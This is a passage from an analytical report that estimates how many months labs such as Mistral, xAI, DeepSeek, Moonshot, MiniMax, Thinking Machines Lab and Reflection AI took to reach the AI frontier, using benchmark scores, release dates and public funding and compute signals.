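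Mistral Large fails just as clearly when judged by lag, since GPT-4 had reached the same level 11.5 months earlier. The 5-point gap equals about seven months of progress at the pace of the time, so the unusual length of GPT-4's lead doesn't explain the whole lag. Mistral Large's confidence interval extends to 128, above GPT-4's score, but Mistral's own results make it unlikely that its model was better. Mistral reported 81% on MMLU and described the model as second to GPT-4 among those available through an API.

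The high rank was mostly due to a lack of competitors, as with Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023. That changed within a week, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

Mistral's first competitive model was Mistral Large 2, released on 24 July 2024. It scores 127.5, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had reached on 9 April, so its lag was 3.5 months. Mistral's lead time, from first public signal to this release, was 13.4 months.

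The first of three reasons for caution is that the result depends on which release date is used for Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI's data to December 2025 have a single entry for the model, dated 18 November 2024, when Mistral released an updated version. That date would make the lag 6.2 months, a narrow fail. The newer data list the two versions separately, and the July date is the right one for a first release.

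Mistral Large 2's score is also uncertain. At 124.3, the bottom of the confidence interval, the model would have been below the original GPT-4 and more than 16 months behind.

The third problem is that Epoch AI has no score for an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. If that version was already as good as Mistral Large 2, the lag was 8.6 months and Mistral fails the test. This is plausible because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured a time horizon of 8.6 minutes for the November version, compared with 6.6 minutes for the April version and 5.4 for the original GPT-4. But the margins of error overlap heavily, so the November version may not have been better.

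Whether Mistral Large 2 passes matters more than it would for most labs' models, because no Mistral model released soon afterwards could count as the pass instead. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 135.3 and was almost eight months behind OpenAI's o1-preview. Based on the available scores, Mistral Large 2 is best recorded as a pass, with a note that the result is in doubt.

### xAI

On 27 February 2023, before Elon Musk's AI company had a name, the technology news site The Information reported that Musk had approached AI researchers about starting a lab to rival OpenAI. They included Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind. This report counts as the first signal because it identified the people and the purpose, although Babuschkin said the project was at an early stage.

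On 11 April, Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. On 14 April, newspapers reported that he had incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March. Anyone searching the state's register could have found the company a month earlier, with Musk listed as a director. The entry proved little on its own, but together with the February report it would have been strong confirmation.

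The GPU purchase is the scale signal. If the chips were comparable to Nvidia's H800, they could have trained a model about the size of GPT-4 in a little over three months. But the buyer was reportedly Twitter, and nobody outside knew how much of the computing power xAI would get. The first such evidence about xAI itself came in December 2023, when the company reported in an SEC filing that it had raised about $135 million and was seeking $1 billion. That still wasn't quite enough for a GPT-4-sized programme. The company announced a $6 billion round in May 2024, less than three months before it released Grok-2.

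The lead time depends heavily on which Grok counts as the first competitive model:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Lag in months | Verdict | Months from first signal | Months from scale signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | None | At least 7.7 | Fails | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 130.8 (December version) | 0, if the August version was as good | Passes | 17.5 | 16.1 |
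| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 139.1 | 2.0 | Passes | 23.7 | 22.2 |

xAI released Grok-1 to a limited group of users less than four months after formally introducing the company. In xAI's own comparison it was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 on three tests, clearly ahead in programming, and behind GPT-4 on all four. That puts it between the two models, and by November a model in that range was already too late to pass. Had xAI released the same model in early September, it would have passed, and the lead time would have been about six months. Few people would have considered it a real rival to GPT-4 on either date.

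xAI announced Grok-1.5 in March 2024. In xAI's own results, the model trailed GPT-4, released a year earlier, on three of the four tests, so xAI was again about a year behind.

Grok-2 very likely passed when it was first released in August 2024, but this is less certain than the table suggests because Epoch AI's score is for an updated version from 12 December. If the August version was equally good, no other model had matched it by then. Even if it was almost 5 points weaker, it would still have passed, because it only had to beat the original GPT-4. In xAI's results, the August version also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

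The older Epoch AI data would lead to the opposite conclusion. In that data, Grok-2 is dated December 2024, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has a single entry, dated May, with a score of 132.3. This makes Grok-2 look 6.6 months behind. In the newer data, the May version of Gemini scores only 127.1, and the higher score belongs to the version released in September. Compared with the September version, Grok-2 was only three months behind, even with the December date.

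Grok 3 passes without these complications. Epoch AI's list of frontier models has OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 at 142.7 that December. Grok 3 scores between them, so the earlier match is o1. Grok 3's entire confidence interval lies above o1-mini's score, so no plausible correction would make it fail.

Counting Grok 3 instead of Grok-2 as xAI's first competitive model adds more than six months to the lead time. It also changes how well the April 2023 report of a GPU purchase indicated the scale of training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, which 10,000 H800 chips could perform in less than five months, so the report pointed to about the right scale. Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations, almost 12 times as many. xAI trained it on Colossus, a much larger cluster that it built in 2024 and that nobody could have predicted from the original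 purchase.

By default, Grok-2 is xAI's first competitive model and the lead time is 17.5 months.

### Reka AI

Reka came closest to the frontier with the least money. Its founders, who had worked at DeepMind, Google, Baidu and Meta, announced the company and $58 million in funding on 27 June 2023. The announcement counts as the first signal because they said they would build large models for businesses. The funding was less than half of what a lab would have needed for a GPT-4-sized programme, so it was not a scale signal.

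In October 2023 Reka announced an assistant, Yasa-1, but offered it only as a private preview. The company's first publicly available model was Reka Flash, a mid-sized, 21-billion-parameter model released on 12 February 2024. Its largest model, Reka Core, followed on 15 April. At most a few dozen people built Core.

Core has no ECI score. In Reka's own tests, it was about level with GPT-4 in school mathematics, programming and difficult science questions, and three percentage points behind on MMLU. Claude 3 Opus, then six weeks old, did better on all four. Reka also reported that human judges preferred Core's answers to GPT-4's. That comparison used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.7 on ECI, four points below the March 2023 original, so Core could have beaten it and still been weaker than the original.

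Reka Core was therefore very close to the original GPT-4, which makes a clear verdict difficult. If it was just below GPT-4, it was 13 months behind. If it was at most a point above, the first model to match it was Claude 3 Opus, and the lag was only 1.4 months. Four tests are too few to settle a difference that small. Reka chose the tests and its model still came out level or slightly behind, so a fail is more likely, but "unclear" is the safer verdict.

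The gap in points is more informative here. If Core was exactly level with GPT-4, it was less than 2 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, the leader that week. At the pace of the time, that was under three months of progress. Reka's small team had come this close to the best model with $58 million, even if Core technically fails the test. Reka had no later model that clearly passed, so its lead time is either 9.6 months or undefined.

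Outsiders first learned how much computing power Reka had in April 2024, when it published its technical report on the models. At its peak the company used about 2,500 H100 chips and 2,500 older A100s. In 90 days the H100s alone could perform roughly a quarter as many operations as the 10,000-chip run. Renting them for that long would have cost $8 million to $16 million, which Reka's funding could cover. A watcher who ignored companies with less than $140 million would have missed Reka.

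### The five labs compared

| | Anthropic | Inflection AI | Mistral AI | xAI | Reka AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 29 December 2020 | 8 March 2022 | 13 June 2023 | 27 February 2023 | 27 June 2023 |
| Scale signal | 28 May 2021 | Mid-May 2022 | 11 December 2023 | 11 April 2023 | None before release |
| First model | Claude, 14 March 2023 | Inflection-1, 22 June 2023 | Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 | Grok-1, 3 November 2023 | Reka Flash, 12 February 2024 |
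| First competitive model | Claude, 14 March 2023 | Unclear: Inflection-1 or none | Mistral Large 2, 24 July 2024 | Grok-2, 13 August 2024 | Unclear: Reka Core (15 April 2024) or none |
| Months from first signal to first model | 26.4 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Lead time in months | 26.4 | 15.5 or never | 13.4 | 17.5 | 9.6 or never |
| Months from scale signal to competitive model | 21.5 | About 13 or never | 7.4 | 16.1 | None or never |

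Anthropic's first public signal was an announcement by its founders' former employer, and xAI's was a press leak about recruiting. Inflection, Mistral and Reka each announced their own launch. None of these signals showed that the lab could afford to build a model near the frontier. Musk's fortune made this likely for xAI, but the first report gave no indication of how much he would spend. Mistral and Reka disclosed their funding on the first day, and both amounts looked too small. Evidence of scale came after six weeks for xAI, about two months for Inflection, five months for Anthropic and six months for Mistral, while for Reka it came only with the release of the model.

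## Chinese labs founded from 2021 to 2023

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, 01.AI and MiniMax started in the same three years as the five Western labs, but their progress is harder to date. DeepSeek passed the six-month test about 20 months after its first public signal. Moonshot probably passed a few weeks after DeepSeek, although none of its models with an ECI score passed until 2026. 01.AI and MiniMax may have passed with models that have no ECI score, or they may never have passed. Except where noted, the scores and lags here are based on Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

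### DeepSeek

High-Flyer, the company behind DeepSeek, is a hedge fund that trades using computer models, and it had a large computing cluster long before an AI lab. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for the Chinese business outlet Waves, describes two clusters. Firefly I cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 GPUs. Firefly II, which High-Flyer started building in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

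In April 2023 High-Flyer announced on the messaging service WeChat that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. It promised to "create a new independent research group, and explore the essence of AGI", as translated by Baptista of Reuters. Yu dates the announcement to 11 April, while Xu (2023) dates it to 14 April in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*. The later date is safer because Xu was writing on 17 April, and the two dates differ by only a tenth of a month. High-Flyer named the new organisation DeepSeek in May and registered it as a company on 17 July.

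| Starting point | Date | Months to DeepSeek-V3 | Months to DeepSeek-R1 | Valid first signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly II cluster | 2021 | 36 to 48 | 37 to 49 | No, it did not show intent |
| Statement on AGI | 14 April 2023 | 20.4 | 21.2 | Yes |
| Company registration | 17 July 2023 | 17.3 | 18.1 | No, the statement came earlier |

The cluster looks like an obvious clue only in hindsight. In May 2023, Yu told Liang that many people still thought High-Flyer had built it to predict prices. Liang replied that a few chips would have been enough for that, but nobody outside the fund could have known this in 2021. The April statement removed most of the doubt about High-Flyer's purpose. Two days later, according to Xu, the fund's managing director repeated that AGI would not be used for trading stocks. Yu also told Liang that some people still suspected a publicity stunt.

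Once the purpose was public, the cluster became strong evidence of scale. Yu cited a Chinese press report that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs, and that High-Flyer was one of them. Yu also said that 10,000 A100s was the generally accepted minimum for training a large model from scratch. The interview appeared on 23 May 2023, the latest reasonable date for DeepSeek's scale signal.

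An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, a third of an H800's. At 25% utilisation, Firefly II, the 2021 cluster of A100s, could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Training a model the size of GPT-4 on it would have taken more than ten months, which is slow but possible for a company that owns its cluster. DeepSeek-V3 required an estimated 3.4 × 10^24 operations, or about 50 days on Firefly II. DeepSeek instead trained it on 2,048 H800s, about a fifth the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect.

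DeepSeek's funding and hiring also gave little early warning. Liang said that venture capitalists wanted quick returns and were unlikely to fund a lab that put research first, so there was no funding round to report. Outside money came much later. Securities Times reported that China's state chip fund planned to invest in DeepSeek, by then valued at more than 300 billion yuan. Tracking senior researchers who left well-known labs would not have helped much either. DeepSeek had been hiring since late 2022, but Liang said that its core technical posts went mainly to new graduates and people one or two years out of university.

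DeepSeek released a set of programming models on 2 November 2023 and its first general-purpose model, DeepSeek LLM, on 29 November.

| Model | Release | ECI score | First model to reach that score | Lag in months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 29 November 2023 | None | GPT-4 at best | At least 8.5 | Fails |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 13.8 | Fails |
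| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 3.4 | Passes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 | Passes |

V2 was only 3 points behind the leader, GPT-4 Turbo, and in Epoch AI's data to December 2025 it was 0.2 points short of the original GPT-4. It does not count as competitive in either version. Xinmin Weekly's *AI大模型之战* (2025) credits V2 with starting a price war among China's largest technology companies, so it mattered commercially well before DeepSeek had a competitive model.

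V3 is the first DeepSeek model with a passing score, and its lag was about half the seven-month average for the best Chinese models. The result is uncertain because V3's confidence interval runs from 128.6 to 135.6, and a score of 130 or less would have put it more than six months behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1, released 25 days later, passes at every point in its interval. *On DeepSeek's r1* reached a similar conclusion at the time, calling R1 the first serious challenge to o1, though slightly weaker.

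DeepSeek may also have passed before V3, with V2.5, a September 2024 update that has no ECI score. V2.5 would have needed only about 2 points more than V2 to pass. If it passed, the lead time would be 16.8 months. On the available scores, DeepSeek's lead time is 20.4 months. A twelve-month cut-off gives the same result, and a three-month cut-off adds less than a month.

### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, a researcher who had co-founded one earlier AI company, registered Moonshot AI in Beijing on 17 April 2023. The register entry did not show what the company would do. On 9 October, Moonshot introduced Kimi Chat, an assistant running on the company's own model that could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at once. At the same time, Chinese media reported that Moonshot had raised nearly 2 billion yuan (about $270 million).

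Moonshot's first public signal came no later than October 2023. Investors had known about the company for months, and an earlier report naming Yang and his plans would move the date back, though probably no earlier than April. The October funding reports were also the scale signal, since $270 million is well above the $140 million minimum for a GPT-4-sized programme. A round of more than $1 billion led by Alibaba in February 2024 confirmed that scale.

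It is much less clear when Moonshot reached the frontier:

| Model | Release | ECI score | First model to reach that score | Lag in months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | None | Probably o1 or o1-preview | 1.1 to 4.3 | Probably passes |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 140.6 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 6.8 | Fails |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 | Fails |
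| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 | Passes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 | Passes |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 | Passes |

Moonshot announced k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, which got nearly all the attention. Like o1, k1.5 was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. In Moonshot's own tests, it was about level with o1 in competition mathematics and programming. Those results probably overstate k1.5's ability. But to pass, it only had to beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, almost 13 points below o1, so it likely passed even if the overstatement is large.

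K2 is better known, but it misses the cut-off with a lag of 6.8 months. Its whole confidence interval lies between the scores of o1-mini and o1, so a small correction to its score would not change that lag. K2 was strong for a model that did not reason at length, scoring 3 points above OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5, but the leading models by then were reasoning models. Moonshot added reasoning in K2 Thinking that November and missed the cut-off again, by about three weeks. K2 Thinking also misses it in Epoch AI's data from December 2025 and May 2026.

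K2.5 is the first Moonshot model to pass on an ECI score, but only narrowly. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, is 0.7 points below it. If K2.5 had scored slightly lower than o3-pro, its lag would have been 7.6 months. K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would still pass with a score 2 points lower.

K3 also restarted the argument about whether China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had, according to an article on the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's website, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. scaling01 (2026) doubted it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none was a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath,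 a very hard mathematics test, K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Using early results, scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's later score is higher, but the lag still falls at the bottom of that range.

If k1.5 counts as its first competitive model, Moonshot took 15.4 months from the October launch, or up to 21 months if the first signal came in April. Using only ECI scores to judge competitiveness would add a year.

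### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, announced in a post on 19 March 2023 that he was forming a company called Project AI 2.0. By "AI 2.0" he meant products built on large general-purpose models, so the post counts as the first signal. The company took the name 01.AI that summer.

01.AI released Yi-34B on 2 November 2023, 7.5 months after Lee's post. It borrowed the model's architecture from Meta's Llama, which drew some criticism, but trained the weights itself. Yi-34B scores 117.0, higher than any earlier open-weight model in Epoch AI's data, including Llama 2 70B and the much larger Falcon-180B.

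This score was still 9 points below GPT-4's. If Yi-34B was slightly better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was the first model to match it, 7.6 months earlier. If it was slightly worse, which its score suggests, the lag was more than 19 months. Yi-34B doesn't count as competitive in either case. Its training compute also suggests it wasn't competitive. Epoch AI estimates that it took 6.1 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/34 of GPT-4's total.

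01.AI's larger models of 2024, Yi-Large in May and Yi-Lightning in October, have no ECI score. Yi-Lightning has the stronger case for being competitive, because Chatbot Arena users ranked it slightly above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If it really matched GPT-4o, it was 5 months behind and passed. If it was only as good as April's GPT-4 Turbo, it was just over 6 months behind and failed. Users often prefer a clear, friendly style to a more capable model, so the rankings aren't enough to establish such a small difference in capability. The verdict is "unclear", and the lead time is either about 19 months or undefined.

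The company was valued at more than $1 billion by November 2023, but a valuation doesn't show how much money a company has. Its scale signal therefore dates from August 2024, when Chinese media reported a funding round of several hundred million dollars.

Five months later, in January 2025, Lee said 01.AI would stop training the largest models and concentrate on smaller, cheaper ones and on applications. The company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, which took over many of its training staff. By March, 01.AI was selling businesses a platform that ran on DeepSeek's models.

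### MiniMax

MiniMax is the oldest of the four companies and was the least publicly visible at first. Its operating company registered in Shanghai in November 2021, according to *超级VC”,又回来了!* (2023) ("The 'super-VC' is back!"), a Chinese article about investments by the technology company Tencent. Co-founder Yan Junjie had been a vice president at SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company. The investment firm Yunqi Capital invested in MiniMax in 2021 but did not confirm it publicly until April 2023.

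Yunqi's confirmation, about 17 months after the registration, is the latest event that could count as the first signal. There may have been an earlier one, since MiniMax released Glow, an app for chatting with invented characters, in late 2022. But people could use Glow without learning that its maker was training general-purpose models. The scale signal came on 1 June 2023, when Reuters reported that MiniMax had raised more than $250 million at a valuation above $1.2 billion. On 31 August 2023 MiniMax became one of the first companies that the Chinese authorities allowed to offer a chatbot to the general public. It called its early models abab.

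None of the MiniMax models that have an ECI score passes:

| Model | Release | ECI score (confidence interval) | Lag in months | Lag at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 146.8 (140.2 to 147.9) | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 146.0 (138.5 to 147.9) | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 June 2026 | 147.8 (143.4 to 150.5) | 9.8 | 6.4 |

The only MiniMax model that may have passed is an earlier one, MiniMax-Text-01, which came out on 15 January 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek-V3. In MiniMax's own tests, it was level with V3 on MMLU but behind it in mathematics and difficult science questions. V3 scores 133.1, so Text-01 could have scored above or below the 130 it needed to exceed.

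MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model released on 16 June 2025, is an even closer case. MiniMax's own results put it roughly level with DeepSeek-R1. If M1 is given R1's score, the first model to have reached that score is o1, and M1 passes by one day. M1 would fail if o1's release were dated to 5 December 2024, when OpenAI put it into ChatGPT, rather than 17 December, when developers got access. A pass this narrow, based on a company's own results, can't support a firm lead time. MiniMax either took 21 to 26 months or has not yet released a competitive model.

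MiniMax first disclosed its spending in December 2025, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. It spent about $11 million on research and development in 2022, $70 million in 2023, $189 million in 2024 and $180 million in the first nine months of 2025. These figures include salaries as well as computing, so MiniMax cannot have paid for a GPT-4-sized programme before 2024, even though it had raised enough money for one by June 2023. Outsiders who saw the funding report had at least half a year before the company began spending on that scale, but they could not have known this until the prospectus came out.

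The Hong Kong exchange's 2023 rules for specialist technology companies allowed MiniMax and Z.ai to list while losing money, as Securities Times explains. A company's prospectus can't count as a signal for earlier years, but it is useful for checking what the earlier signals meant.

### What Chinese and English readers could see

The first news about these labs usually reached English readers quickly. Xu's report on High-Flyer's plan appeared in English on the website of Yicai, a Chinese business news group, three days after the statement. Lee was already famous abroad for his books on AI. The English report on MiniMax came first, and the Chinese article on Tencent cited Reuters for the size of the funding round. It also describes a Tencent investment in another AI start-up, revealed that day by a change in China's company register, which few foreign reporters check.

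English readers mostly missed the important details about DeepSeek. Yicai reported that a hedge fund was interested in AGI. Five weeks later, Chinese readers learned from Yu's interview that the fund had 10,000 A100s, had already assembled a team, and intended to replicate GPT-4 and then go further. A foreign analyst could reasonably have ignored DeepSeek after reading only the Yicai report, but would have had good reason to list it as a possible frontier lab after also reading the interview.

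Yu interviewed Liang again for Waves on 17 July 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation, *Deepseek*, that November, a month before DeepSeek released V3. In its introduction, ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" despite its low profile. It also cited an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the lab had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800.

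DeepSeek published its research papers in English, so language wasn't the only barrier. Foreign specialists noticed V2 soon after its release in May 2024. According to the July interview, SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was impressed by the team. But these were people who read technical papers for a living, whereas the price war had already made ordinary business readers in China aware of DeepSeek.

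General coverage in English came later. On 31 December 2024, five days after V3, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) still introduced DeepSeek as a low-profile start-up and relied on ChinaTalk for the facts. After R1, reporters turned to evidence that was already public. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* drew on Liang's old interviews to examine who was behind the company, and Baptista went back to the WeChat statement of April 2023.

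A reader of Chinese would have learned about DeepSeek's computing power a year and a half before V3. Knowing Chinese would have helped much less with MiniMax, because its investors kept quiet for most of its first year and a half.

### The four labs compared

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | 01.AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 14 April 2023 | By 9 October 2023 | 19 March 2023 | By April 2023 |
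| Scale signal | By 23 May 2023 | 9 October 2023 | August 2024 | 1 June 2023 |
| First model | DeepSeek LLM, 29 November 2023 | Kimi Chat's model, 9 October 2023 | Yi-34B, 2 November 2023 | abab, by 31 August 2023 |
| First competitive model | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | Probably Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | Unclear: Yi-Lightning (October 2024) or none | Unclear: MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025), M1 (June 2025) or none |
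| Months from first signal to first model | 7.5 | 0 to 6 | 7.5 | About 5 |
| Lead time in months | 20.4 | 15.4 to 21 | About 19 or never | 21 to 26 or never |
| Months from scale signal to competitive model | 19.1 | 15.4 | About 2 or never | 19.5 to 24.5 or never |

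## Labs founded since 2024

Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) have each raised billions of dollars, far more than Mistral or Reka had when they released their first models. None of the three has yet released a model that passes the six-month test. Thinking Machines and Reflection released their first large models in 2026, both well behind the frontier, and SSI has released nothing.

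### Thinking Machines Lab

The first public signal of Thinking Machines was a Reuters report on 18 October 2024 that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was raising money for a company that would build products on its own AI models. She launched the company four months later, in February 2025. Her departure from OpenAI in September 2024 does not count as the first signal, because she did not say what she would do next.

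Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, according to The AI Track's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Signs Nvidia Deal*. This was the scale signal, at 14 times the $140 million minimum for a GPT-4-sized programme. The company's first product, released in October 2025, was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further on a customer's own examples). Tinker ran on other developers' open-weight models, so it does not count as a first model.

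In March 2026 Thinking Machines and Nvidia announced a computing partnership. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts it at at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, about 100 times the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect. Deliveries start in early 2027, so the deal is more informative about the company's later models than about its first.

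Thinking Machines released that first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and published its weights. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, a common design called a mixture of experts. The company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text, images and sound. A widely used rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Inkling. That is roughly half the total for GPT-4 and a thirtieth of the total for Grok 3.

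Thinking Machines Lab did not present Inkling as a frontier model. In its release announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the company wrote that stronger open and closed models existed and recommended Inkling as a base for customers to adapt.

In independent testing, Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). That was three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, previously the best American open-weight model. But FutureSearch put Inkling roughly 20 points behind the frontier.

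In October 2026, Inkling scored 25 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* lists a score of 12 on the current version. Artificial Analysis regularly replaces easy tests with harder ones, which lowers the scores of models that have not changed.

Two other models help to bracket the lag, which these scores do not give directly. The first, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, tied for the lead among open-weight models in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Inkling beat K2.6 on two tests of practical office and banking tasks, but Artificial Analysis singled out such tasks as Inkling's strength, so Inkling was probably no better than K2.6 overall. If so, it was at least 7.9 months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached K2.6's ECI score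 on 18 November 2025.

The second is MiniMax-M2.7. Thinking Machines released a smaller model, Inkling Small, on 30 July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 2 points above M2.7. Inkling Small and Inkling scored within a point of each other in October, so Inkling was probably also a little better than M2.7. OpenAI's o3 reached M2.7's ECI score on 16 April 2025, 15 months before Inkling came out.

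Inkling's lag was therefore between 8 and 15 months. The estimate combines two indexes that weight skills differently, but Inkling would have to be clearly better than K2.6 to pass, and the scores contain no evidence that it is.

Thinking Machines' latest model, Inkling 2 Mini, came out on 20 November 2026 and scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. If the index has not changed since, this is 8 points better than the original Inkling but below the median of 23 for large open-weight models. Inkling 2 Mini is good for its size but almost certainly not competitive. It passes text through the same layers several times, so that it can do more with fewer parameters.

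### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in March 2024 and kept it quiet until 7 March 2025. They then announced $130 million in funding and a plan to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by building software that writes code on its own.

That announcement can count as a first signal, though a reader could reasonably have expected the company to build coding tools on other developers' models. Reflection removed that doubt on 9 October 2025, when it announced a $2 billion round to build frontier open-weight models. The round was also the scale signal.

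In June 2026 Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for $6.3 billion, and in July it signed a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). The larger figure overstates what Reflection has secured. FutureSearch notes that Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month and that either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Only about $450 million of the rent, a fourteenth of the total, is therefore certain at any time, though that is still plenty for a GPT-4-sized programme.

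Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026 and let selected users try an early version through a waitlist. It published the weights on 16 October, which is the better release date because anyone could then test the model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, gives unusually full details of its training:

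- Pretraining took less than four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and covered 23.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.
- Reinforcement learning took another four weeks on 10,500 of the chips, so it used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining.

The two stages together took less than two months, and the company had existed for two and a half years.

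In Reflection's own results, Beam matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on coding and agentic tasks, and matched it on reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computing, although Reflection called the reasoning comparison approximate. The company conceded that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable.

Beam would probably fail the six-month test even if all of this were accurate. GLM-5.2 was available by 15 July, when Thinking Machines compared Inkling with it, so Beam came at least three months later. The best open-weight models of early and mid-2026 were 3.4 to 6 months behind the frontier. If GLM-5.2 was typical of them, a model equal to it in mid-October was 6.4 to 9 months behind.

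The independent score is less flattering. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the fifth-best model scored 54:

| Model | Score, version 4.3.2 (October 2026) | Points behind the best model (58) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi, open-weight) | 46 | 12 |
| Beam | 30 | 28 |
| Inkling Small | 26 | 32 |
| Inkling | 25 | 33 |

By mid-October Inkling had fallen 11 to 18 months behind. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the gap in points, Beam was 9 to 15 months behind at release. This conversion is crude, but it leads to the same verdict as the company's results. Both sets of results also put Beam slightly ahead of Inkling. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix bugs in real software, Reflection reported 80.9 for Beam and 77.6 for Inkling.

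Accounts differ on how close Beam came to the Chinese models it was meant to rival. Xiaomi's model was 16 points ahead, a much larger gap than readers of Reflection's announcement would have expected.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, left the company in May 2024. On 19 June he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, with no commercial releases before then. The announcement is an unusually clear first signal. A signal of the lab's scale followed in September, when SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation.

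SSI raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Two months later Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI and failed, then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists these events and puts SSI's staff at about 50.

The largest deal came on 27 July 2026, when SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold, according to NVIDIA (2026). The announcement mentioned a "substantial investment" without giving the amount. The usual estimate is $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion, and FutureSearch found figures on business-profile websites ranging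 from $3 billion to an invented $14.1 billion.

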